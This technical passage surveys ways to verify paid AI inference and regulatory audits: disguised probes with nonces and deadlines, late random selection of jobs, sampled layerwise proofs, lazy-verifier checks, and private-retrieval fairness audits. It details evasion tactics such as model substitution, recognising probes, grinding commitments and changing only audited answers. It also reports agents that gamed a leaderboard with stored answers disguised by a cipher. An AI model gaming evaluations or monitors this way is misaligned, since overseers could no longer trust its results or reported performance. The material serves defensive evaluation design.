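Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, generate tasks in much the same way to help websites distinguish AI agents from simple scripts. In their test, eight language models got 96.5 percent of the answers right, so an evaluator should expect honest providers to get a few wrong. They also warn that anyone with both the seed and the templates could compute the answers directly. The gateway can therefore show the provider the nonce, but it must not reveal the secret key.

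The gateway sends the task together with its terms, which name the provider and the model and set an expiry time, say 30 seconds away. The provider returns its answer with a digital signature that covers the answer, the task, the terms and the nonce. If the response arrives in time, the gateway accepts it, marks the nonce as used and rejects any later response that uses it.

The nonce also determines the question, so a replayed answer will almost certainly be wrong, even if the provider signs it again. The provider can't prepare answers in advance either, because it doesn't know which shipments the emails will mention.

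The gateway should mix the provider's identity into the seed so that each provider gets different emails. If two providers receive the same emails, one can copy the other's answer and sign it as its own, even if the terms name the provider. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) points out a similar gap in an earlier scheme that rewards workers for training machine-learning models. That scheme doesn't use the worker's identity to generate the proof of training, so it can't stop one worker from claiming another's model.

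Naming the model prevents a provider that sells several models from later claiming that a poor answer came from a cheaper one. The expiry time gives the provider little time to consult others. It also lets the gateway delete old nonces, since it rejects late responses. Accepting only one response per nonce stops a provider from using one answer for two assignments, or from submitting several answers in the hope that one passes.

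### How much stored answers help

Suppose the template has 1,000,000 equally likely variants and a provider has stored the right answers to 10,000 of them. The chance that its cache contains the next probe is 1 percent. If each answer cost 1 cent to produce with the large model, the cache cost 100 dollars and covers about ten of every thousand probes. The provider in the running example could have answered those ten honestly for 10 cents. A worker that has never installed the large model and would otherwise fail most probes has more reason to use a cache, but the cache would still help it pass only about one probe in a hundred.

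This calculation holds only if the variants need different answers. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a timed test that lets a website check that a visitor is an AI agent and not a person. The prototype has 20 stories, each in three parts with three questions per part. Each session uses one story and one question from each part, which gives 540 combinations. Xu and colleagues argue that combining questions this way makes replay and precomputation infeasible, but the combinations contain only 180 different questions. A visitor that saved every question it met would have seen about 81 percent of them after 100 complete sessions, and could work out the answers without a time limit. Xu and colleagues also say that the operator must replace the stories periodically and retire any that become known.

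A provider can also learn the template itself. Once it has seen enough emails about late deliveries, it can write a short program that finds the heaviest delayed shipment in any of the million variants. Xu and Li therefore recommend keeping the templates private and replacing them from time to time, because repeated use gradually reveals them. The question also needs many possible answers. If the gateway had asked whether the heaviest shipment was late, a provider could guess correctly half the time, however many variants there were.

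An evaluator that reuses public problems has no protection against stored answers. ORO runs a contest for shopping agents on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members earn cryptocurrency for AI work. Competitors submit agents, evaluators run them on shopping tasks, and the best agent earns money. According to Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They matched each query to a stored product number and scored more than 90 percent, sometimes recording only "Processing" as their reasoning. When the organisers began screening submissions for stored answers, some competitors disguised the product numbers with a simple cipher.

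ORO kept the public problems as a qualifying round and added a daily race on unseen problems. Stored answers to the 30 public problems don't help with 30 new ones, but an agent that can really find a cheap red speaker can probably find a cheap blue charger too. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that qualified with good scores generally did well on the hidden problems, and that the organisers removed some agents with stored answers during the races. This is the organisers' own account, and it gives no scores for the agents they removed. Each race also reveals its hidden problems, so ORO needs a new set every time. Generating variants from a nonce would make this easier, provided competitors couldn't write a program that solves any problem built from the templates.

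### Choosing the nonce

A nonce protects the evaluator only if the provider can't choose it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to each response to show that the provider holds a record of computation consistent with the advertised model. The scheme uses two nonces, one of at least 128 bits from the customer and one of 256 bits from the provider. Without the customer's nonce, the provider could reuse its own and send back an old response whose proof would still be valid.

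The provider's nonce mainly protects the provider. It feeds into the model's random choice of words, so a customer can't repeat a request with the same randomness to uncover the model's internal probabilities. Song makes the nonce a random number because a counter would show each customer how many requests the provider was handling for others. However, a provider could draw several nonces and keep whichever response it liked best, and Song says the scheme doesn't prevent this.

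In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a lighter scheme in which a trusted party, such as the provider, signs a statement linking a request to its response. The customer may include a nonce in the request, which then appears in the signed statement. Guan says this helps to detect replay when the person checking also uses a freshness window, issue times or some other replay rule. A customer who drew the nonce a few seconds ago can compare the two values. An auditor who receives many signed statements a month later can't tell whether one is a repeat without keeping a list of nonces or checking the dates. The statements can carry issue and expiry times, but a dishonest signer can write any time it likes, so an evaluator should rely on its own clock wherever it can.

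The two schemes also differ in what they establish beyond freshness. Guan states that a valid signature doesn't prove which model ran. A provider could answer with the small model, include the new nonce, sign everything correctly and pass every check. Song's scheme relies on the proof to rule this out, since its nonces only tie the proof to the current request.

### Setting the deadline

A deadline can only catch a provider that needs more time than an honest one. Xu and colleagues had an unusually favourable case because they wanted to exclude humans. Their agent took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, while they calculated that a person would need at least 148 seconds to read an average passage and type the answer. They set the limit at 15 seconds. They based the human estimate on published reading and typing speeds, not trials, but the gap is wide enough that people would still miss the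 deadline even if the estimate were considerably off.

In paid inference, cheating is usually faster than honest work, because a small model tends to answer more quickly than a large one and a provider can look up a stored answer in milliseconds. A deadline therefore helps mainly against slower methods, such as asking a person, waiting for another provider's answer, or loading the large model only when a probe arrives.

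Shortening the deadline also makes honest providers miss it more often. The invented figures below show how often an honest provider would respond late, and its chance of missing the deadline at least once in 20 assignments.

| Deadline | Honest responses that arrive late | Chance of at least one late response in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.1% | 2% |
| 30 seconds | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 seconds | 2% | 33% |
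| 15 seconds | 4% | 56% |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 88% |
| 5 seconds | 38% | Over 99.9% |

If loading the large model takes a minute, a 30-second deadline prevents that trick as well as a 10-second one, and honest providers time out a twentieth as often. The last column assumes that delays are independent. In practice they cluster at busy times, so an honest provider may miss several deadlines in a row. The evaluator also needs to allow more time for longer answers and for models that reason before replying.

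The trial by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of how often honest participants fail. They tested one capable agent in 20 sessions, and in two of them it took longer than 15 seconds in at least one round. Wrong answers also ended some sessions early. The agent completed only 47 of a possible 60 rounds, and since a session that stops early loses at most two rounds, at least seven must have stopped early. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent completes the test reliably, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

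An evaluator should treat a late response as void rather than as proof of cheating, and send a new task with a new nonce. It also has to count the void assignments, because a provider could let suspicious tasks expire and wait for easier ones. If 5 percent of probes time out but only 0.5 percent of comparable customer requests do, the provider is probably avoiding the probes.

Deadlines also cause disputes, since only someone who was watching when an answer arrived can confirm that it was on time. Cao and colleagues raise this problem for blockchains that rely on submission deadlines, where a newcomer who finds two conflicting records can't tell which is authentic without trusting somebody. A provider can protect itself by publishing a commitment to its answer in a public, timestamped log before the deadline. This would show that the answer existed by then, even if the evaluator later claimed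 otherwise.

### Forwarding the task to an honest machine

A nonce and a deadline can't show whose machine did the work. A dishonest reseller can forward a probe to the genuine model's official API, then sign the answer and return it. The answer will be new, correct and specific to the assignment. Forwarding might add a fifth of a second to a response that takes an honest provider three to ten seconds, so no reasonable deadline would expose the forwarding.

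Xu and colleagues accept forwarding, because anyone who can get a model to complete their test in time counts as an agent for their purposes. A reseller's customer might not object either if the reseller forwarded every request to the genuine model. The harm comes from forwarding only suspected probes. This is another form of special-casing, and the evaluator can counter it only by disguising the probes better.

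Deadlines are more useful for checking whether ten workers on an open network are ten separate machines. The evaluator can send each worker a different task at the same moment, with a deadline too short for one machine to finish all ten.

Gonka, a network whose members host language models, applies this idea in short rounds called sprints. Gadaev, Liberman and colleagues describe the design in *Transformer-Based Proof-of-Work*. When a sprint begins, every worker derives the same seed from the latest state of the blockchain, and that seed sets the weights of a random model with about 5.5 billion parameters. Nobody can compute answers in advance because the weights don't exist until the sprint begins, and a shortcut that works for one sprint's model won't work for the next. Each worker also derives a second seed from its own public key, so it can't submit another worker's results.

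The worker then runs the model on one candidate number after another. Gadaev and colleagues call these numbers nonces too, although the worker picks them itself. About one in 900 produces an output close enough to a target to count as a hit, so the number of hits measures how much computation the worker did during the sprint. A machine posing as two workers must divide its time between them, so it finds about half as many hits for each.

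Results from the sprint are weak evidence of the service that customers get afterwards. A worker could rent extra machines for the sprint and return them when it ends. Gonka's workers also know when a sprint is under way, and during it they run a random model instead of the one customers pay for. They could therefore pass with excellent results and still answer customers with a smaller model.

### When the fields give the probe away

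If the gateway attaches a nonce and a 30-second deadline only to its probes, the provider can recognise them without reading the question. The gateway must therefore put the same fields on ordinary jobs, with values from the same range. Crynux's *Task Lifecycle* describes a network in which every new task carries a nonce, and applications create validation tasks by the same procedure as ordinary ones. The blockchain rejects any task whose nonce is not unique.

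Guan leaves nonces optional so that existing software keeps working, and recommends that services strongly encourage them. Optional nonces are riskier than required ones because, until most customers use them, a request with a nonce will tend to come from someone who intends to check the response. A provider could give those customers the large model and everyone else the small one.

An outside evaluator can't change what other customers send, so it may do better to leave out the visible fields. It can keep the nonce in its own files, use it only to generate the emails about deliveries, and ignore late answers. The provider then sees an ordinary request with unfamiliar details. But the evaluator gets no signature covering the nonce and the terms, which would have helped it prove its case to a third party.

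C-SWON, another Bittensor project, documents a system whose labels appear to defeat its purpose. Workers on its test network receive a task and return a plan specifying which AI services to call and in what order. Evaluators run the plan and score the result. The tasks come from a public file that workers could memorise, so evaluators replace about 17.5 percent of them with synthetic variants. According to C-SWON's *3.4 Anti-Gaming Mechanisms*, workers cannot distinguish these from real tasks.

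However, C-SWON's *3.6 Synthetic Task Protocol* gives each synthetic task an identifier that starts with "syn_" and cuts its budget and time limit by 15 percent. Evaluators send the identifier and both limits to workers, as C-SWON's *2.2 WorkflowSynapse Protocol* specifies. The logs in C-SWON's *7.2 Validator Logs* support this, because the readable identifier "code_001" appears in both a worker's log and an evaluator's log. But no worker's log there shows a synthetic task, and the sample task in C-SWON's *4.2 Workflow Plan Design* has a different style of identifier, so the software may rename tasks at some undocumented step. Even then, a worker could look up the task's description in the public file and notice that its budget had dropped from 0.02 to 0.017.

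A worker may not need to recognise the synthetic tasks, because their descriptions and reference answers stay the same. A stored plan will still work if it fits the tighter limits. In the project's scoring example, a plan costs 0.0072 units of the network's currency and takes 4.1 seconds, against limits of 0.05 units and 10 seconds. The same plan would also fit the synthetic task's limits of 0.0425 units and 8.5 seconds.

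C-SWON's second defence is to calculate which task each evaluator sends from that evaluator's key and the current block number. This stops a worker from copying a plan that another worker has just sent to a different evaluator. Workers could still use cached plans, although the documentation says this method makes them useless. The key and the block number are both public, so workers can calculate the schedule in advance, and the published formula chooses among only 50 tasks, so 50 stored plans would cover them all. C-SWON retires a task once more than 70 percent of workers have scored above 0.90 on it for three scoring periods in a row, but by then most workers may have a stored plan for it.

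The project could fix most of this with the secret value it already uses to generate the "syn_" identifiers. It would need to give every task a random identifier of the same form, draw all limits from the same range, and use the secret value to change the task's content so that the old answer no longer fits.

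## Choosing which jobs to check after the work is delivered

With late selection, a gateway lets the provider answer every request, then checks a random sample of the finished jobs. Because these are its customers' own jobs, the gateway doesn't need to send probes or disguise them.

Suppose the provider in the running example recognises 90 percent of probes, so that its small model answers only 4 percent of them. If the gateway sends 20 probes, the chance that the small model answers none is 44 percent. The small model did 40 percent of the finished jobs, so if the gateway instead draws 20 of those at random, the chance that none came from the small model is about 1 in 27,000. Both figures assume that a check always identifies the small model's work.

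Choosing jobs after delivery makes checking more expensive. The gateway knows the answers to its own probes, but nobody has the right answer to a customer's request, so the gateway has to run the job again on a trusted copy of the model or get the provider to prove that the advertised model did the work. The gateway also has to see real traffic, so most outside benchmark operators can't use this method.

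Late selection depends on the order of events:

1. The gateway and the provider fix the terms, including the model, its settings and the deadline.
2. The provider does the work.
3. The provider commits to the result by signing a digest of it.
4. A random value becomes public.
5. That value determines which jobs the gateway checks.

If the terms were not fixed before delivery, the provider could claim that the customer had ordered the cheaper model. If the random value that selects the jobs were revealed before the provider committed to its results, the provider could redo those jobs on the large model. The customer would already have the original answer, but the provider could deny having sent it unless it was signed. Some checks also examine intermediate results that the customer never sees.

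### A draw that anyone can repeat

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, build this order into the Open Inference Market, a proposed network where people rent out idle graphics cards. Before sending out a job, the gateway signs an "envelope" that states the price, the deadline, the model's digest and the software versions. The envelope also names the round of a randomness beacon that will determine whether the job is audited. The worker returns a signed answer, and both sides then sign a receipt that covers the job, a digest of the answer, the usage and the amount due.

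The receipt goes into a public log that allows additions but no changes. After the deadline for logging it, the beacon publishes its value, and the network audits the job if

H(label, H(receipt), beacon value) / 2²⁵⁶ < *p*

H is a hash function that turns any input into a number from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, so the left side is a fraction between 0 and 1. The label is fixed text that identifies the rule. The audit rate, *p*, is the probability that the network checks a given job. If *p* is 0.001, the network audits a job whose receipt produces 0.00043 but not one whose receipt produces 0.62. Because each receipt has a different hash, one beacon value gives every job its own draw.

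Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation, so an operator can't secretly spare a friendly worker or keep auditing one it dislikes. Hiding a receipt doesn't help a worker, because the network treats a job without a receipt as aborted or disputed and doesn't pay for it as it would for an unselected job. If the gateway refuses to sign a receipt, the worker can open a dispute using the envelope and its own signed answer.

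The calculation shows which jobs the network should audit, but it can't show that anyone audited them properly. An auditor replays each selected job under published rules about hardware, settings, comparison and appeals, and a worker that fails can lose unpaid earnings. Lin and Zhang plan to introduce public random selection and independent auditors in the third of four stages. BeeNet, the live network they present as an early example, is at the first stage, and its operator runs the audits. All 32 requests that Lin and Zhang sent to BeeNet succeeded, but they could not verify its internal workings and did not test the selection rule.

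### Sampling the stages of one job

Replaying a job requires a copy of the model, which the gateway may not have. The provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof, but proving a whole computation takes far more work than running it. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) therefore apply late selection within a single job, a method they call Sampled Layerwise Proofs.

A language model computes in layers, each passing a set of numbers to the next. The method divides this computation into stages and makes the provider commit to the numbers at every boundary. After the provider has committed, a random draw picks the stages it must prove. Neighbouring stages share one committed boundary, so the provider can't present one set of numbers as the output of stage 7 and another as the input of stage 8. The provider must always prove the first and last stages, which tie the computation to the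 customer's request and the answer.

Suppose there are *M* stages that the draw could pick, *b* of them are false, and the auditor samples *n*. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that a check of a dishonest job finds it dishonest:

*d* = 1 − C(*M* − *b*, *n*) / C(*M*, *n*)

C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no false stage. With one false stage, *d* is *n*/*M*.

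For Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, Lim and Yong divided the computation into 163 stages. Their prototype always checks the first and last stages and samples three of the other 161. If one of those 161 stages were false, an audit would have a 3/161, or 1.9 percent, chance of catching it. If the provider cheated in the same way on every job, an auditor would need 37 audits with separate random draws for a 50 percent chance of catching it, and 160 for a 95 percent chance. Lim and Yong can pack twelve requests into one proof to save money, but those twelve share a single draw and count as one audit.

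A single false stage is hard to catch, but it saves the provider very little. Lim and Yong point out that altering one boundary in an otherwise honest computation makes the stages on both sides false, and replacing a long stretch makes many stages false. If a provider faked 80 of the 161 candidates, checking a sample of three would catch it about seven times in eight.

The method is still far from commercial use. The 70-billion-parameter run handled at most eight tokens and took almost 14 hours, of which committing and proving took 21 minutes. In a test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving five sampled stages plus the two compulsory ones took 22 percent as long as proving all 47. The chance of catching a single false stage was 11 percent, so sampling reduced the chance of detection by more than it reduced proving time. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which is developing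 a network that will use the protocol, though they are open about these limits.

### Grinding

Grinding means trying many candidate submissions until the random check misses the false part. A provider can do this when the sample depends only on its own commitment. A designer may choose this arrangement because a hash of the commitment looks random and nobody else has to supply a value, but the provider can calculate the hash too. It can fake some stages, make a commitment and see which stages the hash selects. If the sample includes a fake, the provider changes a number in that fake and tries again until the sample includes none, and the evaluator sees only that last attempt.

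Suppose there are 25 candidate stages, 12 are false and the evaluator samples three. A fair draw misses all the false stages about 12 percent of the time, so a provider that grinds, repeating the draw until it misses them all, needs about eight attempts on average. With ten sampled stages it would need about 11,000. With 14 it could never succeed, because only 13 stages are genuine.

Lim and Yong timed these attempts using GPT-2, a small language model. They faked one boundary in an honest computation, which made two of 25 candidate stages false. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker only had to commit to the fake boundary again, without rerunning the model. At that speed, eight attempts take a tenth of a second and 11,000 take less than two and a half minutes. A fair draw of ten stages should have caught the fake 65 percent of the time, but over 200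 trials the attacker escaped after three attempts on average and 16 at worst.

As a control, they fixed the commitment before drawing the sample with a value from outside. Across 2,000 such values, a ten-stage sample missed the fake 33.9 percent of the time, close to the 35 percent the formula predicts. The values were numbered labels, not output from a real beacon, so the control tested only the order of events.

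An outside value isn't enough if the provider can submit several commitments for one request. Suppose it submits eight different fakes, each with 12 false stages out of 25, and chooses among them once the beacon value appears. If the evaluator samples three stages, the chance that at least one fake escapes detection is about 65 percent. The evaluator must therefore accept exactly one commitment per request and name the beacon round in advance, as the Open Inference Market does in its envelopes.

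Retries can give the provider the same advantage. If it can report a crash after an unlucky draw and restart under a new job number, it gets another draw. The evaluator should tie every retry to the original request, commitment and random value.

A provider can also refuse to answer audits it would fail. In the example with 12 false stages, it would refuse 88 percent of audits and pass the rest, so an evaluator that counted only completed audits would see a perfect record. The evaluator should set a deadline for proofs and treat silence as a failed check, with some allowance for real outages. Lim and Yong leave the penalty to the service's operator. Their software can accept an outside random value, but the operator has to supply the beacon, the deadlines and a register that enforces one commitment per request.

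### Checking the people who check

An evaluator that pays others to replay jobs must make sure they do it. Most jobs are done honestly, so a verifier that skips the replay can report no problems and usually be right. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses late selection to address this problem in a network where each worker holds one section of a model.

A scheduler assigns one worker to compute each section and several others to verify it. It chooses them using a verifiable random function, a calculation that uses a secret key. The output looks random to everyone else, but it comes with a proof that the holder of the key calculated it correctly and had no choice about the result. Unlike a beacon, the function lets the scheduler know the value before everyone else.

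After the first worker finishes, the verifiers recompute its section and commit to the numbers they get for the last token. Those numbers depend on all the earlier tokens, so a verifier can't skip most of the text. The scheduler then uses the random function to choose which numbers to check. Each verifier must reveal its values for those numbers, and a program on a blockchain compares them with the first worker's, allowing for small rounding differences. If a tenth of a lazy verifier's numbers were wrong, a random choice of 44 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one wrong number.

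Inference and verification jobs also arrive through the same interface, so that a worker can't choose to be honest on only one kind. A worker may not be able to tell them apart when a job starts, but it probably soon can, because inference generates an answer token by token, while verification processes a finished text in one pass and then requires the worker to publish a commitment. The scheduler also has to keep its proof of the assignments secret until the work is done, since anyone who has the proof can work out who is verifying whom.

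One version of Wang and colleagues' protocol seems open to grinding, although they argue that nobody can predict the checked positions when committing. That version chooses the positions by hashing everyone's commitments. The last verifier to commit can see all the others, so it could keep changing its wrong numbers until the hash selects positions where its numbers are correct. In the version with the random function, it would also need the scheduler's help. Deriving the positions from a beacon value published after the last commitment would prevent both attacks.

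They estimate that verification costs about 1 percent as much as inference, because processing a finished text in parallel is faster than generating it one token at a time. This estimate looks too low. It equals the prompt's share of all the tokens, but a verifier must also process the answer, and the network pays several verifiers per section.

### When the auditor has to send the requests

An auditor without access to customers' jobs can still delay part of its selection until after delivery. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe an auditor that sends requests as an ordinary customer would. With every reply, the provider includes a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. After receiving the reply, the auditor identifies itself and demands a proof comparing those scores with the ones the advertised model would give at full precision.

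Committing to the scores slowed the service by 1 percent or less in experiments. Proving a request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it, even though the proof ran in an enclave, a protected area of a processor, rather than using slower methods that rely on mathematics alone. At a setting meant to flag fewer than one honest reply in 100,000, the test caught at least 40 percent of replies from a smaller model and between 1 and 10 percent of replies from the right model run with coarser arithmetic.

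Guo and colleagues calculate that about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests, even if each check of a dishonest reply has only a 1 percent chance of detecting it. This holds only if one flagged reply is enough to reject the provider. To protect honest providers, they suggest tolerating three flagged replies in 3,000. The same provider would then fail on only about a third of days, but it would be very unlikely to go a month without failing.

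The auditor's requests must still look like customers' requests, since Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell them apart. This assumption gets weaker over time, because each time the auditor reveals itself, the provider gets another confirmed example of an audit request. At 3,000 examples a day, the provider could soon train a classifier to detect them. The auditor could avoid this by having customers demand the proofs. Every reply already carries a commitment, so a beacon could select from all the replies after delivery.

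### Sampling compared with proving every reply

If a provider proved every reply, no one would need to choose which replies to check. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but research groups have been closing the gap over the past two years. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights (its learned numbers). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. At its reported rate of about 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

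Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports an overhead of about 72 times the computing time of an ordinary inference system, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes, and a customer needs about 17 seconds to check it on an ordinary processor. The provider spends 39 minutes preparing each model, and that preparation covers about 16 million requests.

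In the running example, answering a million requests a day with the large model costs 10,000 dollars. If computing time accounts for that whole sum, proving every reply at 72 times the cost would add about 720,000 dollars a day. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 720 dollars, and rerunning one in a thousand on a trusted copy would add about 10 dollars. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic measured the overhead against processing a prompt, which takes less time per token than writing a reply, so the multiple would probably be lower for long answers.

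In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a similar overhead for a different system. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable covers every generated token, the point where the model stops and any random choice of words. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and Ticong reports that its main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Anthropic also tested checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. Sable doesn't hide the model's weights, so Solberg intends it for openly released models.

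Both systems prove the work of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Most services don't run this version. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's version at every token. Solberg found that Sable's version and the ordinary model preferred the same next token at 86 percent of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version for its proofs to match the replies it sent.

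For routine work, sampling is much more cost-effective, because a provider that saves money by substitution has to do it often. But a customer who depends on one particular reply gets little protection when only one reply in a thousand is checked. Infobae reports that one use Anthropic suggests is proving that a specific model carried out a given safety analysis. In that case, paying 72 times the normal cost for one reply may be reasonable.

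### Keeping records for a later check

Nobody knows at delivery which jobs the draw will pick, so the gateway has to keep records of all of them. At an audit rate of one in a thousand, it stores a thousand conversations for every one it checks.

A replay needs the full request, including earlier messages, along with the settings, the reply and any random seed. Checks on a model's internal work need more data. Guo and colleagues estimate about a kilobyte per token for the scores in their scheme, so a million 1,000-token replies a day would take up about a terabyte of storage daily. With Sampled Layerwise Proofs, an auditor that finds something suspicious can ask for more stages later, but only if the provider has kept the whole computation.

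In the Open Inference Market, the public log contains digests and accounts but no requests or answers. Each request's digest includes a random string to stop outsiders from guessing the request. The service tells users in advance that it keeps each request under restricted access while an audit is still possible, then deletes it. Even so, an auditor who replays a job has to read what the customer wrote. At first, Lin and Zhang would send outside workers only jobs whose customers have explicitly agreed to let strangers' machines read them.

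A gateway can reduce the exposure by choosing which jobs to check within minutes of delivery and immediately deleting the unselected requests, but it would then have no evidence if a customer complained about one of them a week later. It can also limit what auditors take away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes drawing random samples from records that the operator has already committed to, and examining them in rooms with no network connection. With FlashProve, customers can check the proofs of their own replies, so no third party has to read the conversation.

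Some customers will refuse to let the gateway keep their requests, and the gateway must hide those refusals from the provider. Otherwise, the provider will know which jobs nobody can check and can send just those to the small model.

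## Declared audits that hide which answers count

A regulator often has no access to customers' jobs and can't pose as a customer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify a company before an audit. The company may also answer through an interface built for the audit, where it knows that every request is a probe. The regulator can still hide from the company which answers will decide the result.

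Most research on this problem deals with fairness in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women, the gap is 0.12. The regulator sets a tolerance and fails any provider whose gap in the audited cases exceeds it. A provider that expects to fail can change some of its answers to the regulator and keep treating customers as before.

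A provider needs to change very few answers if it knows which cases count. Suppose the regulator audits 400 cases, 200 from each group, and the gap between the groups' rates is 0.01 above the tolerance. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes are enough.

The regulator can include some known-answer probes. If there are *k* of them, each going unrecognised with probability *q*, and the provider has changed *m* of *n* answers, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one change as

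1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

With five probes, a *q* of 0.8 and two changes in 400, the chance is about 2 percent.

### Retrieving an answer without revealing which

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which one. Downloading the whole database would also hide the choice, but it would reveal every answer. Practical schemes instead use encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

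Suppose a provider's database contains four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the regulator wants the third. The regulator sends the provider the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the regulator can decrypt. The provider did the same work on all four answers, and it can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, so it doesn't know which answer the regulator wanted.

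A dishonest provider could still change the database between requests. It could also corrupt one entry and see whether the regulator complains, which would reveal that the regulator had requested that entry. *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) prevents both by making the provider commit to the database with a digest and checking every reply against it. Even a dishonest provider's digest ties the provider to one fixed database. This protection adds roughly 10 to 50 percent to the data exchanged per request.

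### The audit step by step

Godinot and colleagues build an audit called R²esPIR on this scheme:

1. The regulator and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider answers all 2,000 and sends the regulator a digest that fixes its answers.
3. The regulator chooses 400 applications at random, includes a few known-answer probes, and retrieves the answers privately.
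4. The regulator calculates the gap in the retrieved answers and checks the known ones.

Retrieval takes little time or bandwidth at this scale. With a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. Fetching 400 answers would take less than half a second. With a database of 8 gibibytes, one retrieval took 3.6 seconds, and de Castro and Lee report a one-time preparation of about 200 seconds on a single processor core. The provider also has to answer five times as many cases as in an ordinary audit of 400.

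Private retrieval only protects the person asking. In this scheme, the provider stores its answers in a table and each reply contains a whole column, so the regulator can read neighbouring answers as well as the ones it audits. This matters to a provider that wants to keep its model secret, and it contradicts Godinot and colleagues, who say that the regulator learns only the answers it audits.

Late selection would achieve much the same result with simpler tools. The provider could commit separately to each of the 2,000 answers, and the regulator could then name its 400 cases and have the provider reveal only those answers. But private retrieval keeps the regulator's choice secret even after the audit, so the regulator can reuse the same known-answer probes.

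### How much harder cheating becomes

Because the provider doesn't know which 400 cases count, it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000. A random sample can also show a larger gap than the full set, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing has to bring the gap well below the tolerance. According to Godinot and colleagues' theorem, the provider will pass with probability at least 1 − *δ* if it makes

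*m* = (*g* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*_min)) × *N*_min

well-chosen changes, rounded up. Here *g* is the true gap, *ε* is the tolerance, and *n*_min and *N*_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audited sample and the candidate set.

In the example, *g* − *ε* is 0.01, *n*_min is 200 and *N*_min is 1,000. For a 95 percent chance of passing, the square root is about 0.209, so *m* is 220, or 11 percent of all answers, compared with 0.5 percent when the provider knew the cases. The chance that five known-answer probes catch a change rises from about 2 percent to about 37 percent.

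This comparison overstates the benefit, because the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives 198. Both versions add a margin that covers every possible pattern of answers and is much larger than typical sampling error. The figure of 220 also requires a tolerance of at least 0.209, since the provider can't reduce the gap below zero. A regulator with that tolerance would accept approval rates of 40 and 60 percent for two groups.

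The table shows what the provider can expect if the tolerance is 0.21 and the true gap is 0.22. The chances of passing are estimates from a normal approximation that assumes approval rates near one half, where sampling error is greatest.

| Answers changed out of 2,000 | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that five probes catch a change | Chance of passing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
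| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| 85 | 95% | 16% | 80% |
| 220 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 63% |

A provider that accepts a 50 percent chance of passing needs to change only ten answers, the same fraction as two in 400, and is no more likely to be caught. Detection rises only because a provider must change extra answers to pass reliably. A provider that wants the best chance of passing undetected would change about 90 answers and succeed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if it knew which cases counted. Hiding the cases therefore helps, but much less than the rise in detection from 2 to 37 percent suggests.

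In the first row, a provider that changes nothing still passes the audit 40 percent of the time, because 400 cases are too few to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably.

### Audit size and group balance

A larger audit reduces the over-correction, because a larger sample resembles the candidate set more closely. If the regulator audits 1,600 cases out of 8,000, the formula gives 459 changes, or 5.7 percent of the answers. Five probes would then catch a change only 21 percent of the time. The larger audit is still better for the regulator, because an unfair provider is less likely to pass by luck and the audit has room for more known-answer probes.

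Enlarging only the candidate set does little for detection. With 400 audited cases out of 20,000, the formula gives 2,194 changes, which is still 11 percent of the set. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large candidate set partly because the number of changes grows with it, but detection in their own formula depends only on the share changed. A better reason is that a large set can represent more of the provider's ordinary work.

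Groups of unequal size help the provider. If one group makes up 10 percent of both sets, each change in that group has a large effect on its approval rate, so the formula gives only 96 changes in 2,000. Godinot and colleagues suggest drawing the audited cases separately from each group to avoid a severe imbalance.

The regulator should also divide its known-answer probes equally between the groups. Changing 1 percent of the answers in either group moves the gap by 0.01, but that takes fewer changes in the smaller group, so a provider will prefer to change answers there. If the regulator spreads its probes in proportion to group size, most of them will be in the larger group, which the provider leaves alone.

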